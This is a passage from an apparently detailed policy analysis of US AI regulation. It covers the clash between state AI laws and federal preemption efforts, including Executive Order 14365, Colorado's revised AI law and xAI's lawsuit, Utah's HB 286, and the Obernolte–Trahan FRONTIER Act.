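The best argument for state rules is that Congress has not passed general ones. Under the House version, a state that found in 2027 that a new AI product was harming its residents could not have enforced a law aimed at that product until 2035, unless Congress acted first. Amodei called a moratorium without a federal plan "the worst of both worlds", because states could not act and there would be no national policy as a backstop. So far he has been right to doubt Congress. At the December 2026 panel, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, did not expect one either.

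States can also try different rules and learn from each other's mistakes. Fiefia used the old phrase "laboratories of democracy" for this, and Colorado is a fair example. In 2024 it passed a broad law on AI systems that make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire or insure them. Businesses objected, and the legislature postponed the law in 2025. That year, other states introduced about a dozen broad bills on businesses that use AI but enacted none of those on algorithmic discrimination, according to MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025). They mostly chose narrower laws and disclosure requirements instead. If Congress had made Colorado's law national in 2024, the whole country would have had to live with its flaws until Congress fixed them.

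Some of the experiments favour industry. Utah, Texas and Delaware have set up regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new products under government supervision.

Hayden goes further and argues that the states are converging. He reviewed 276 AI-related laws enacted between 2023 and 2025 and found the same concerns in Republican and Democratic states, including child safety, transparency and human control over important decisions. This is good evidence against the idea that each state is pursuing different goals. The compliance problem remains, however, because two laws with the same aim can impose different duties, and Hayden concedes that the laws' definitions and language vary. The retreat from broad laws has also been incomplete. Connecticut's governor signed one in 2026 after CCIA had asked him to veto it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case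 for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Butler proposes a compromise in which Congress would match the strongest state protections and courts would resolve any direct conflicts that remain. This should be acceptable to a company that mainly wants consistency, but not to one that wants lighter rules.

### How many of the bills bind developers

Wagener supported his case with a count of 1,134 state bills "to regulate AI" introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Most of the laws did not regulate AI companies. In November 2025, MultiState, which tracks state legislation, reported nearly the same totals, 1,136 bills and 136 laws, and sorted the laws by what they require. A deployer is a business that uses an AI system.

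| What the law does | Number of laws |
|---|---|
| Puts no duty on private developers or deployers | 110 |
| Puts duties on deployers | 16 |
| Puts narrow duties on developers, mostly concerning health and companion chatbots | 6 |
| Puts broad duties on developers | 4 |

Ten of the 136 laws bind developers, and those ten amount to less than 1 percent of the bills introduced. The four broad laws include a Texas law against using AI to encourage self-harm or crime, and a California law that stops companies from arguing in court that an AI system caused harm on its own. Only SB 53 deals with catastrophic risks from frontier models. It cannot have been among CCIA's 131, because the group's data ended on 10 July and Newsom signed it in September. New York's RAISE Act followed in December.

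People on both sides of the argument have said that the figure of more than 1,000 state AI bills overstates the amount of regulation. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, reviewed the bills and judged in *Mythbusting the supposed “1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation”* that roughly 40 percent were not really about AI and that about 90 percent of the rest put no specific requirements on developers. He doubted that more than about 40 bills a year mattered for frontier AI, and thought most of those would never pass. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, thought only a few dozen were substantive regulation, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2025). Counts based on wider definitions are higher. IAPP (2026), an association of privacy professionals, cites a count of 589 bills on private-sector AI in 2025, while Gluck and colleagues counted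 210 that could affect private companies, including through government purchasing.

A small number of laws can still impose a large burden. One law in California can bind every frontier developer in the country, and Colorado's law is missing from the 2025 figures because it passed in 2024. Duties on deployers also affect what developers can sell. But to show that the burden is large, supporters of preemption would have to name the laws that cause it and say what each one costs. Of MultiState's 136 laws, 65 restrict deepfakes, and few senators wanted to defend suspending those.

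### Why the opposition crossed party lines

Republican legislators had passed AI laws of their own. Democrats introduced more than 75 percent of the AI bills that Gluck and colleagues tracked in 2025, but Republicans introduced nearly 41 percent of those that became law. In 2024, Blackburn's state had passed the ELVIS Act, which protects people's voices from unauthorised imitation. Some Republican senators valued their states' AI laws and disliked the threat to broadband grants, according to Axios (2025). Others' concerns included deepfakes, jobs and the rights of state governments, The Markup (2025) reported. Outside the Senate, the moratorium's opponents included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors.

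Cruz blamed China, Newsom and "radical left-wing groups" for the defeat and did not mention the Republican officials. Markey said the vote showed that Congress would not sell out children and communities "to pad the pockets of Big Tech billionaires", according to Nextgov's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025). The opponents only had to agree that states should remain free to regulate AI, not on how to regulate it, which is why they could defeat the moratorium without being able to write a national law.

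Markey alleged a different kind of capture from the one critics saw in Altman's proposed licence. A licence adds a duty, which critics suspect an incumbent can bear more easily than its rivals. The moratorium would have lifted duties from startups and large companies alike, so it could not have kept newcomers out. Any loss would have fallen on the people the state laws protected. The moratorium therefore fits what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, and should be compared with the laws it would have suspended.

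Two facts support Markey's charge. Large companies made the ban a lobbying priority, and it would have suspended state laws without creating any federal duties in their place. The ban was also very broad, and Hayden thinks earlier attempts at preemption would very likely have ended existing state regulation of social media as well. But free-market groups wanted the ban for reasons consistent with their general opposition to regulation, and a supporter could sincerely have expected Congress to use the time to write a national law. The Senate struck out the moratorium, so it never took effect.

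The two accusations are also aimed at different companies. Sacks, who supported the moratorium, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture for backing state regulation, while Microsoft and Meta wanted to stop states from regulating AI. Altman supported the licence in 2023 and the moratorium in 2025, though a wish to keep out rivals could explain only his support for the licence.

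## Executive Order 14365 and the pressure on Colorado and Utah

After the moratorium failed twice in Congress, President Trump tried to restrain state AI laws with the powers he already had. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, told federal agencies to sue states, withhold grants and look for existing federal law that might override state laws. In Colorado, the administration joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI against a law on discrimination, and the state replaced that law with a narrower one. In Utah, the White House opposed a Republican's AI safety bill, which then failed. Both outcomes suited companies that wanted fewer rules, but it is much harder to show that a company caused either one.

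### What the order directs

The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and complains that state laws form a patchwork that is hardest on startups. It also accuses states of making companies build ideological bias into their models and of regulating beyond their borders. The only state law it singles out is Colorado's. Most of the text assigns work to federal officials:

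| Who | Task | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney General | Set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court | 10 January 2026 |
| Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March 2026 |
| Commerce Department | Announce that states on the list cannot get certain broadband funds | 11 March 2026 |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state AI laws | 11 March 2026 |
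| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Consider a federal disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws | 90 days after the Commerce list |
| White House advisers | Draft a preemption law for Congress | No date |

The order does not define "onerous", but the list must include laws that require models to alter "truthful outputs" and laws that may force companies to disclose information in a way that violates the Constitution, especially the First Amendment. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act work mainly by disclosure, so they are natural candidates for the second group, although the order mentions neither.

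The broadband money comes from a federal programme that helps states extend high-speed internet. States on the list would lose only "non-deployment" funds, which are for purposes other than building the networks. Under the order, every agency must also consider attaching conditions to its discretionary grants. A state could qualify by not enacting a conflicting AI law, or by agreeing not to enforce one while it received the money. The Senate had rejected a similar funding condition five months earlier.

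The order gave David Sacks, then the president's special adviser for AI and crypto, a role in almost every task. Officials had to consult him on the lawsuits, the list, the discretionary grants and the work of both commissions, and he was to co-write the proposal to Congress. Two months earlier, he had accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture through state regulation.

### Why an order cannot void a state law

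Executive Order 14365 does not suspend any state law. Federal statutes and the regulations that agencies issue under them can displace state law, but a president's instructions to his own officials cannot, because Congress has not enacted them and they bind nobody outside the government. The order's wording largely reflects this limit. It says that the administration must work with Congress to create a national standard, and that officials must carry out its instructions "consistent with applicable law".

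The administration therefore has to find another law that the states have broken. The order suggests that state AI laws may unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, but the Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in National Pork Producers Council v. Ross (2023). The order also suggests that existing federal regulations may preempt the state laws, but Congress has never passed a general AI statute under which an agency could have written such regulations. The FCC's authority comes from statutes about communications by wire and radio, and it isn't obvious that these statutes let the agency decide what an AI developer must publish about its models.

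The First Amendment argument is more promising for the administration, at least against some laws. Governments routinely require companies to disclose plain facts about their products, but a law that made a developer publish its opinion on a disputed question would be easier to challenge. A risk assessment contains both fact and opinion.

The threat to funding has a different weakness: Congress may attach conditions to the money it gives states, but an agency can apply only the conditions that Congress has authorised. The order reflects this limit by cutting off broadband funds only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". A legally unsound threat can still work, because a state that expects to win in court might prefer to avoid years of litigation and doubt about its grants. A legislator with a bill still in committee has even more reason to wait.

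### Colorado's 2024 law and its own authors' doubts

Colorado's 2024 law, Senate Bill 24-205, covered the use of AI in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance and education, and had little to do with the catastrophic risks that SB 53 addresses. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, developers and the businesses using their systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Developers had to disclose how they had trained a system and what risks of discrimination it carried. Businesses using the system had to run a risk management programme, assess the system's impact and tell people when it played a part in a decision about them. Only the state attorney general could enforce the law, with penalties of $20,000 per violation.

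The officials responsible for the law had misgivings from the start. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) collects their statements, which help xAI's case but are on the public record. Governor Jared Polis expressed "reservations" when he signed the bill in May 2024 and warned that a patchwork of state laws could hamper innovation. Weeks later he, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, announced that they wanted to revise the law. In August 2025 Weiser called it "really problematic". The legislature met in a special session that month but only postponed the law until 30 June 2026.

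All of this happened before the executive order. By March 2026, the Colorado AI Policy Work Group had drafted *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026), which would repeal the 2024 provisions and replace them with new ones.

### xAI's lawsuit and the Justice Department's intervention

xAI sued Weiser on 9 April 2026. It argued that it was a developer under the law because customers could use its chatbot, Grok, to screen résumés or process mortgage applications. Its main claim was that the law would force it to change what Grok says to suit the state's views on race, in violation of the First Amendment. The company also called key terms too vague to follow. It has no offices in Colorado, and it objected that the law could apply to a system built and used entirely elsewhere if the decision affected a single Colorado resident. After the pork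 case, that last objection is unlikely to succeed on its own, but xAI also alleged that the burden on interstate trade far outweighs any local benefit.

On 24 April the Justice Department (2026) asked to join the case on xAI's side. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported that the department had never before intervened in a case against state AI regulation. The department argued that Colorado's law violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. It did not rely on preemption or interstate commerce, the two grounds the executive order had specified. The law required companies to prevent unintended differences in outcomes between races or sexes, which in the department's view would push them to adjust their systems by race and sex. The law also exempted discrimination meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

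The department's argument about the exemption is stronger, because the state was treating some uses of race more favourably than others. But the exemption allowed companies to use AI in this way and did not require it. The argument about unintended differences is too broad. Federal employment law has long barred some hiring practices that disadvantage a racial group without a good business reason, even when the employer meant no harm. A court that fully accepted the department's reasoning would cast doubt on those rules too.

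The executive order had also misdescribed the law. It warned that Colorado's ban might force models to give false answers to avoid a "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups. The statute's words, as xAI quoted them, were "unlawful differential treatment or impact". By omitting "unlawful", the order made the ban sound broader than it was, because the ban would not have covered differences that no other law forbids. The Justice Department had a partial answer, arguing that a company would have to judge for itself what was unlawful before any court had ruled, and would probably overcorrect to be safe.

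### A stay that the state agreed to

Enforcement stopped on 27 April, but accounts differ on how. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reported that a federal court had issued a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that a judge imposes on one side at the other's request. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* reported that xAI, the Justice Department and Weiser had jointly asked for the pause.

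The court papers confirm Bloomberg Government's account. In *Minute Order*, Magistrate Judge Chung (2026) granted "the parties' Revised Joint Motion" and called its contents a stipulation, meaning an agreement between the two sides. He reasoned that a stay would save the parties the cost of litigating, promote efficiency and do no harm to anyone outside the case. To win an injunction over the state's objection, xAI would have had to show that it was likely to succeed, and Chung didn't discuss in the order whether the law is constitutional.

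The judge had to let the department join the case, so its entry was not a victory on the merits either. A civil rights statute gives the United States an unconditional right to join an equal protection case once the attorney general certifies that the case is of general public importance. Weiser also did not oppose the department's entry, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*.

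The court's order bars Weiser from enforcing Colorado's AI law or its replacement against any company, not only xAI. It lasts until 14 days after the court rules on an injunction that xAI has yet to request, and Weiser may not later pursue violations from before that date. If the court ruled on 1 March 2027, for example, a company could ignore the new law until the middle of that month without risking a penalty from him. The order goes further than Weiser's statement in the joint motion, quoted in Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado’s AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation*, that he did not intend to enforce the law or any replacement until he had finished writing rules for it. He seemed to be giving up little, because the law was two months from taking effect and the legislature was expected to replace it.

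Colorado adopted its final rules on 19 November 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*. That gave xAI 28 days, until about 17 December, to ask for the injunction. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) warned that xAI might not file, and the order does not specify what happens in that case. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 whatever xAI does. At the start of December, the court had let the United States join the case and approved the stay, but it had not ruled on any of the constitutional claims.

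### What the narrower law changed

Rodriguez and Senator James Coleman introduced the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 1 May 2026, four days after the stay. It passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

The rewrite removed the main provisions of the 2024 law. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) lists the duty to take reasonable care against discrimination among those removed, along with risk management programmes, annual impact assessments and a duty to report discrimination to the attorney general within 90 days. A developer now has to tell its business customers what its system is for, what kinds of data it was trained on and where it should not be used. A business must notify people before the system influences an important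 decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the business has 30 days to explain the system's role. The person can then ask to correct wrong data and have a human reconsider the decision, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, if he thinks it can be fixed.

Colorado stopped requiring companies to check their software for discrimination in advance, which matters because a rejected applicant seldom knows how the software treated everyone else. Discrimination by software remains illegal, and people who suffer it can still sue under older civil rights laws. The new statute sets out how courts should divide the blame between the developer and the business that used its system.

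xAI may have gained more than most. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) excludes general chatbots if nobody markets or intends them for important decisions about people and their terms of use forbid it. The developer of a chatbot like Grok could probably meet this test by changing its terms and its advertising, though it would have to stop promoting the product for screening job applicants. A startup whose only product is hiring software has no such way out. Microsoft and Google had asked the EU for much the same division of duties. The startup is still better off than under the 2024 law, because its own duties shrank too.

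The rewrite also removed most of what the Justice Department had challenged. The new law doesn't ban algorithmic discrimination, so it has no exemption for diversity. If xAI continues its lawsuit, it will probably have to amend its complaint and rely more on its objections to mandatory disclosure and to the law's reach beyond Colorado.

xAI's lawsuit could not have prompted the working group's draft, which came first. The executive order is a more plausible influence, since it named Colorado three months before the draft's date. But Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez had wanted to revise the law since June 2024, eighteen months before the order. The lawsuit may have hurried legislators who had twice failed to agree on a revision, though they also faced the end of their session in mid-May and the old law's start date in June. Policy clearly moved toward what business wanted. Under Carpenter and Moss's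 test, anyone alleging capture would still have to show that the 2024 law served the public better and that pressure from companies, rather than the officials' own doubts, produced most of the change.

Business groups kept pressing after the rewrite. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked Colorado on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce to delay the new duties until at least twelve months after the final rules, or else to phase them in or grant a grace period. His complaint about timing was fair, because the state was finishing its rules only weeks before companies had to follow them. He also asked the state to publish an estimate of compliance costs. Weiser had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", and Crenshaw noted that this promise was not binding. The final rules kept the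 1 January date, and a company that refuses a human review as commercially unreasonable will have to support its refusal with specific evidence. In practice, the stay already gives companies some of the time the Chamber wanted.

### Utah's HB 286

Utah's HB 286, written by Republican legislator Doug Fiefia, was much closer to SB 53 than to anything in Colorado. It would have required developers of the most advanced models to publish plans for managing severe risks and protecting children, and it would have protected employees who reported dangers.

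On 12 February 2026 the White House sent a letter opposing the bill and calling it "unfixable", which left Fiefia little to negotiate. The bill died. The administration had no law to challenge in court, but the executive order had already raised the possibility of making federal grants conditional on a state not enacting such laws. Utah's legislators also had a political reason to listen, because the letter came from a president of their own party.

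The letter is hard to reconcile with the administration's stated concerns. A duty to publish a safety plan does not require a model to give false or ideological answers, and large developers were already publishing similar plans under California's law. The White House had also promised in the order not to ask Congress to preempt otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, one of the bill's two main subjects. But that promise covered only the proposal to Congress, so officials could still oppose a child safety bill by other means.

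Markey's charge that preemption serves large technology companies would fit HB 286 if one of them had asked for the letter. Without evidence of such a request, the letter shows only that the White House was willing to act against a state bill that would have bound large developers. Officials who believed that any state safety law would slow the country in a race with China would have sent the same letter.

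Fiefia later won his Republican primary despite having opposed the White House on AI. This is weak evidence that voters supported his bill, because they choose candidates for many reasons.

### The March framework and the FTC's proposal

On 20 March 2026 the White House published the legislative framework that the order had called for. It asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that place undue burdens on the industry. It would also have kept states from regulating how companies develop their models, which SB 53 and the RAISE Act both do. The framework had no legal force, but bills now before Congress also address whether to preempt state AI laws.

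The FTC, the agency with the most direct route to preemption, published a proposed policy statement on 1 July, almost four months after the order's deadline. Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) describes the statement's subject as AI systems that steer their outputs toward objectives the company has not disclosed. Federal law forbids companies to deceive consumers. Under the order, the FTC was supposed to conclude from this that a state cannot require a developer to alter a model's truthful answers, because the developer would have to break federal law to obey the state's.

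The privacy group EPIC replied that the FTC lacks the power to override state law in this way. EPIC has a good case, because the FTC Act has no clause that expressly preempts state law, and a policy statement explains how an agency reads a statute but doesn't bind the courts. A conflict between the two laws would also be hard to find. If the deception lies in hiding the objective, a developer could obey both by telling its users what the state requires.

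A state law that plainly compels false answers would help the FTC. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that the federal proposal specifically mentioned Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed.

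## The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

The 2025 moratorium would have suspended state AI laws without replacing them. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years and, in exchange, required large developers to undergo audits and report serious incidents to the federal government. In July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. By November Trahan was rewriting it to allow stricter state laws.

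### The June draft

The draft was 269 pages long, and much of it concerned workforce training, cybersecurity and research. Its safety duties drew heavily on state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, pointed out that some of the transparency provisions copied California's SB 53 almost word for word. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year to publish a safety framework, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations. The draft's deadlines for incident reports, as given in Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), were the same as California's.

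The draft's main addition to SB 53's requirements was an outside audit. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that a licensed private auditor would have examined each large developer every six months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that evaluates AI systems, would have issued the licences. The draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI and let it write binding rules for auditors. Illinois had just passed its own frontier safety law, SB 315, which also requires audits, but Bullock noted that the law gives the state no explicit power to write binding rules for auditors.

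In exchange, states could no longer have enforced any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The draft defined development as what a developer does before deploying a model, including training it and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could still have enforced laws on the use of AI and laws that apply to businesses generally. In a document published with the draft and reported by Roll Call, Trahan's office said the bill would preempt a California law requiring summaries of training data and part of another on watermarking. It said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but the draft did not distinguish this from preemption. The preemption and the audit duty would both have expired after three years, according to Broadband Breakfast.

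### Who backed the draft and who objected

*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reported that two trade groups, the software association BSA and the Information Technology Industry Council, backed the draft. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from other industry groups, unions and civil society. In *The Obernolte-Trahan AI Proposal*, Paul Steidler of the Lexington Institute, a think tank, praised the draft as perhaps the most consequential thing Congress had done on AI.

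The House Democrats' commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) noted. The consumer groups Public Citizen and Public Knowledge also criticized it. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO union federation, said she would applaud a serious effort to regulate dangerous AI but opposed any attempt to "tie the hands of states", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, told Roll Call that the bill would turn the existing floor of state laws into a federal ceiling. ARI was already running advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state.

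On 16 June, 203 state legislators wrote to Congress demanding that it remove the preemption clause. The signers were 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). They warned that a freeze would hamper them while AI was advancing quickly. The group was bipartisan, like the coalition that defeated the moratorium. But the signers were defending their own powers, and they made up less than 3 percent of the roughly 7,400 US state legislators.

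### Bullock's case for repairing it

Bullock wanted to fix the draft. He called it the best federal framework for frontier AI publicly proposed so far, but concluded that its preemption clause would make it do more harm than good if Congress passed it unchanged.

Bullock argues for federal rules first because SB 53 sets no standard for safety frameworks. He says xAI complies with a bare-bones document that describes its practices in general terms. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could have set a "minimum quality" for such documents. He also expects that serious AI risks will eventually require federal regulators, and he wants Congress to start now because an agency needs years to build expertise. He conceded that the department might do the job badly, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had generally signalled scepticism about AI safety.

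Bullock found two gaps in the draft's duties. The draft protected employees who reported a violation of federal law, but not those who reported a serious danger that broke no law. It also left unclear what would happen if an auditor found a developer's safeguards inadequate. CAISI could have fined a company for failing to hire an auditor or hand over records, but perhaps not for ignoring the auditor's advice. Trahan's office indicated that it might fix both gaps.

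The preemption clause worried Bullock most. He would have accepted federal rules on transparency, audits and incident reports that replaced only state rules on the same subjects. But the clause used the phrase "specifically regulating", which appears in no existing preemption statute, so nobody could be sure how far it reached. Courts could have asked only whether a state law named AI development, or they could have looked at the law's practical effect. Bullock expected them to look at the effect, as the Supreme Court did in 2012 when it treated a ban on selling certain meat as a regulation of slaughterhouses.

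On that reading, the draft could have voided a law that applied only to companies operating chatbots, if retraining the model was the only realistic way to comply. Several states have child safety laws that might fit this description. Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly have preempted Colorado's new law on automated decisions and a Texas ban on developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. He was more concerned about the laws that states would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029, as models became more capable.

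If Bullock is right about the draft's breadth, it would have voided state laws on subjects for which it created no federal duty. That would support the claim that preemption itself was valuable to industry, but it would not show that a company wrote the clause. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, and Trahan said she joined him because of the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model.

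### The order against Claude Fable 5

On 12 June, eight days after the sponsors released the draft, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos. Bullock writes that in practice the order required Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public entirely, presumably because the company could not check every user's nationality. The administration was worried about the model's ability to help with cyberattacks. Bullock takes no position on whether the order was wise, which he thinks depends on how serious the vulnerability behind it was.

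He objected that the government had to improvise, using powers that were not designed for frontier AI and may not have covered the case, and that it gave Anthropic no due process. Bullock called the result a de facto licensing regime. Congress had never passed the licensing law that Altman asked for in 2023, yet the government had now kept a competitor's model off the market.

The order fits poorly with Sacks's claim that Anthropic steers regulation to its own advantage, although one hostile decision does not rule out influence elsewhere. It also gave every large developer a new reason to want a federal law. A developer that might otherwise lose its main product overnight would benefit greatly from a statute that sets out when the government can stop a model, for how long, and what right of appeal the developer has. It could support such a law even if it had no interest in burdening startups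 or escaping state rules.

### Whom the FRONTIER Act covers

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with two more Republicans and two Democrats, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). They had kept the draft's safety provisions and moved most of the rest into separate bills. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. A company's duties depend on its revenue and spending on AI development over the previous three years, and larger developers must also meet all the requirements for smaller ones.

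| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year; register and pay a fee |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Have a licensed verification organisation assess its safeguards, with a report at least every six months |

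The spending test changes who counts as large. A developer that has earned $100 million in three years and spent $2 billion on AI would fall below SB 53's revenue threshold but count as large under the FRONTIER Act. A developer that earned $600 million last year but has spent $400 million on AI in three years would count as large in California but not under the federal bill. One that has spent $3 billion and earned nothing would avoid the larger duties under both.

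None of these companies is a startup in the usual sense, so the bill gives little support to the claim that safety rules shut out small rivals. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, defended the bill mainly by pointing to the exemption, saying that it covered "only the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)).

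A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and rules for licensing verifiers. This addresses Bullock's complaint about xAI's framework. The same official could raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending, but only a new act of Congress could lower them to cover startups. The greater risk of capture is that an official sympathetic to industry might raise the thresholds until they exclude some companies that need oversight, though the bill directs the official to keep covering developers whose work presents catastrophic risk.

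Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $1 million per day, whereas penalties under SB 53 do not accrue daily. State attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports and sue under the federal act, so states would keep a role in enforcement even where they lost the power to write rules.

### The emergency power

Section 8 of the bill sets out a procedure for the kind of action the government took against Fable 5. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary would have to notify the developer first and give it a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would need written findings and would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made new findings. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million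 a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days of receiving a provisional order, and the secretary would have to justify the order at that hearing. But a court could not ordinarily review the order until the secretary had issued a final one, so a company could lose a product for six weeks before a judge looked at the reasons.

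The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Whether it would have prevented the Fable 5 order depends on why the order was issued. The bill defines catastrophic risk by the same casualty and damage thresholds as SB 53. The Commerce Department could still issue an export restriction based on a lesser national security concern, because section 8 would not cover it.

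ARI objected that the developer still makes the initial decision to release a risky model. Under the bill, the company is the first to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, and it has a strong incentive to decide that they do. For very large developers, a licensed verifier would check that judgment and would have to refer any imminent danger to the secretary within 72 hours. If the danger is not imminent, the bill penalises a developer for failing to respond to the verifier's findings, but does not explicitly penalise it for failing to correct the problem.

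### What states could still do

Section 9(b) would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" concerning disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification of how developers manage those risks, or incident reports. Unlike the June draft, the bill sets no end date for the ban.

The savings clause preserves four kinds of state law:

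- laws that apply generally and do not target AI developers
- rules on how businesses and individuals use AI, as long as they put no duties on developers over the training, testing or release of models
- protections for minors
- rules on the AI systems that state governments themselves buy or use

This is much closer to the one-to-one exchange Bullock had asked for. California's law on training data would probably survive, since it is not about catastrophic risk, and so would state laws protecting children from chatbots, even those that bind developers. SB 53's whistleblower protections may survive too, because the three areas concern what developers report, not how they treat employees. Those protections matter more than they did in June, because the bill does not protect people from being fired for reporting a critical safety incident. ARI complained that the bill gives whistleblowers no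 way to report violations, though it does let any member of the public report such an incident confidentially.

The bill does not define "new". The word could refer to any state law passed after the federal act, in which case SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 would remain in force. Policy Gradients, a publication of the conservative-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, said the clause would affect new state laws "going forward". But "new" could also mean any duty that goes beyond the federal ones, whenever the state imposed it. The sponsors seem to have had existing laws in mind, because the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names those three statutes as examples of what the clause targets. A court would give more weight to the bill's text than to a summary, and the text supports either reading.

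The difference would matter from the first day. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* pointed out that preemption would take effect immediately, while the market for auditors would take years to develop. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, then on the broader reading California could lose the power to enforce its framework requirement that day, but the federal requirement would not apply until a year later. The six-monthly assessments would start later still if the department took more than a few months to license a verifier.

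ARI also feared that courts would apply the clause to laws protecting patients and consumers. The wording on incident reports gives some support to this fear, because it covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and lists serious safeguard failures among them, without saying that the failure must threaten a catastrophe. Courts might therefore question a state law that required developers of medical AI systems to report errors that injured patients. The heading refers to frontier AI, which would help the state defend its law, but Congress could remove the ambiguity by adding a few words.

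### Who supported the FRONTIER Act

The changes won over several critics of the draft. Bullock now called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", in a list of endorsements (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*). Encode, which had co-sponsored SB 1047, called it a step in the right direction. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on auditing, praised the bill but asked Congress not to preempt state laws before their federal replacements were ready. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation liked it for the opposite reason to most safety groups, calling it "light-touch" regulation that left everyone outside the frontier alone.

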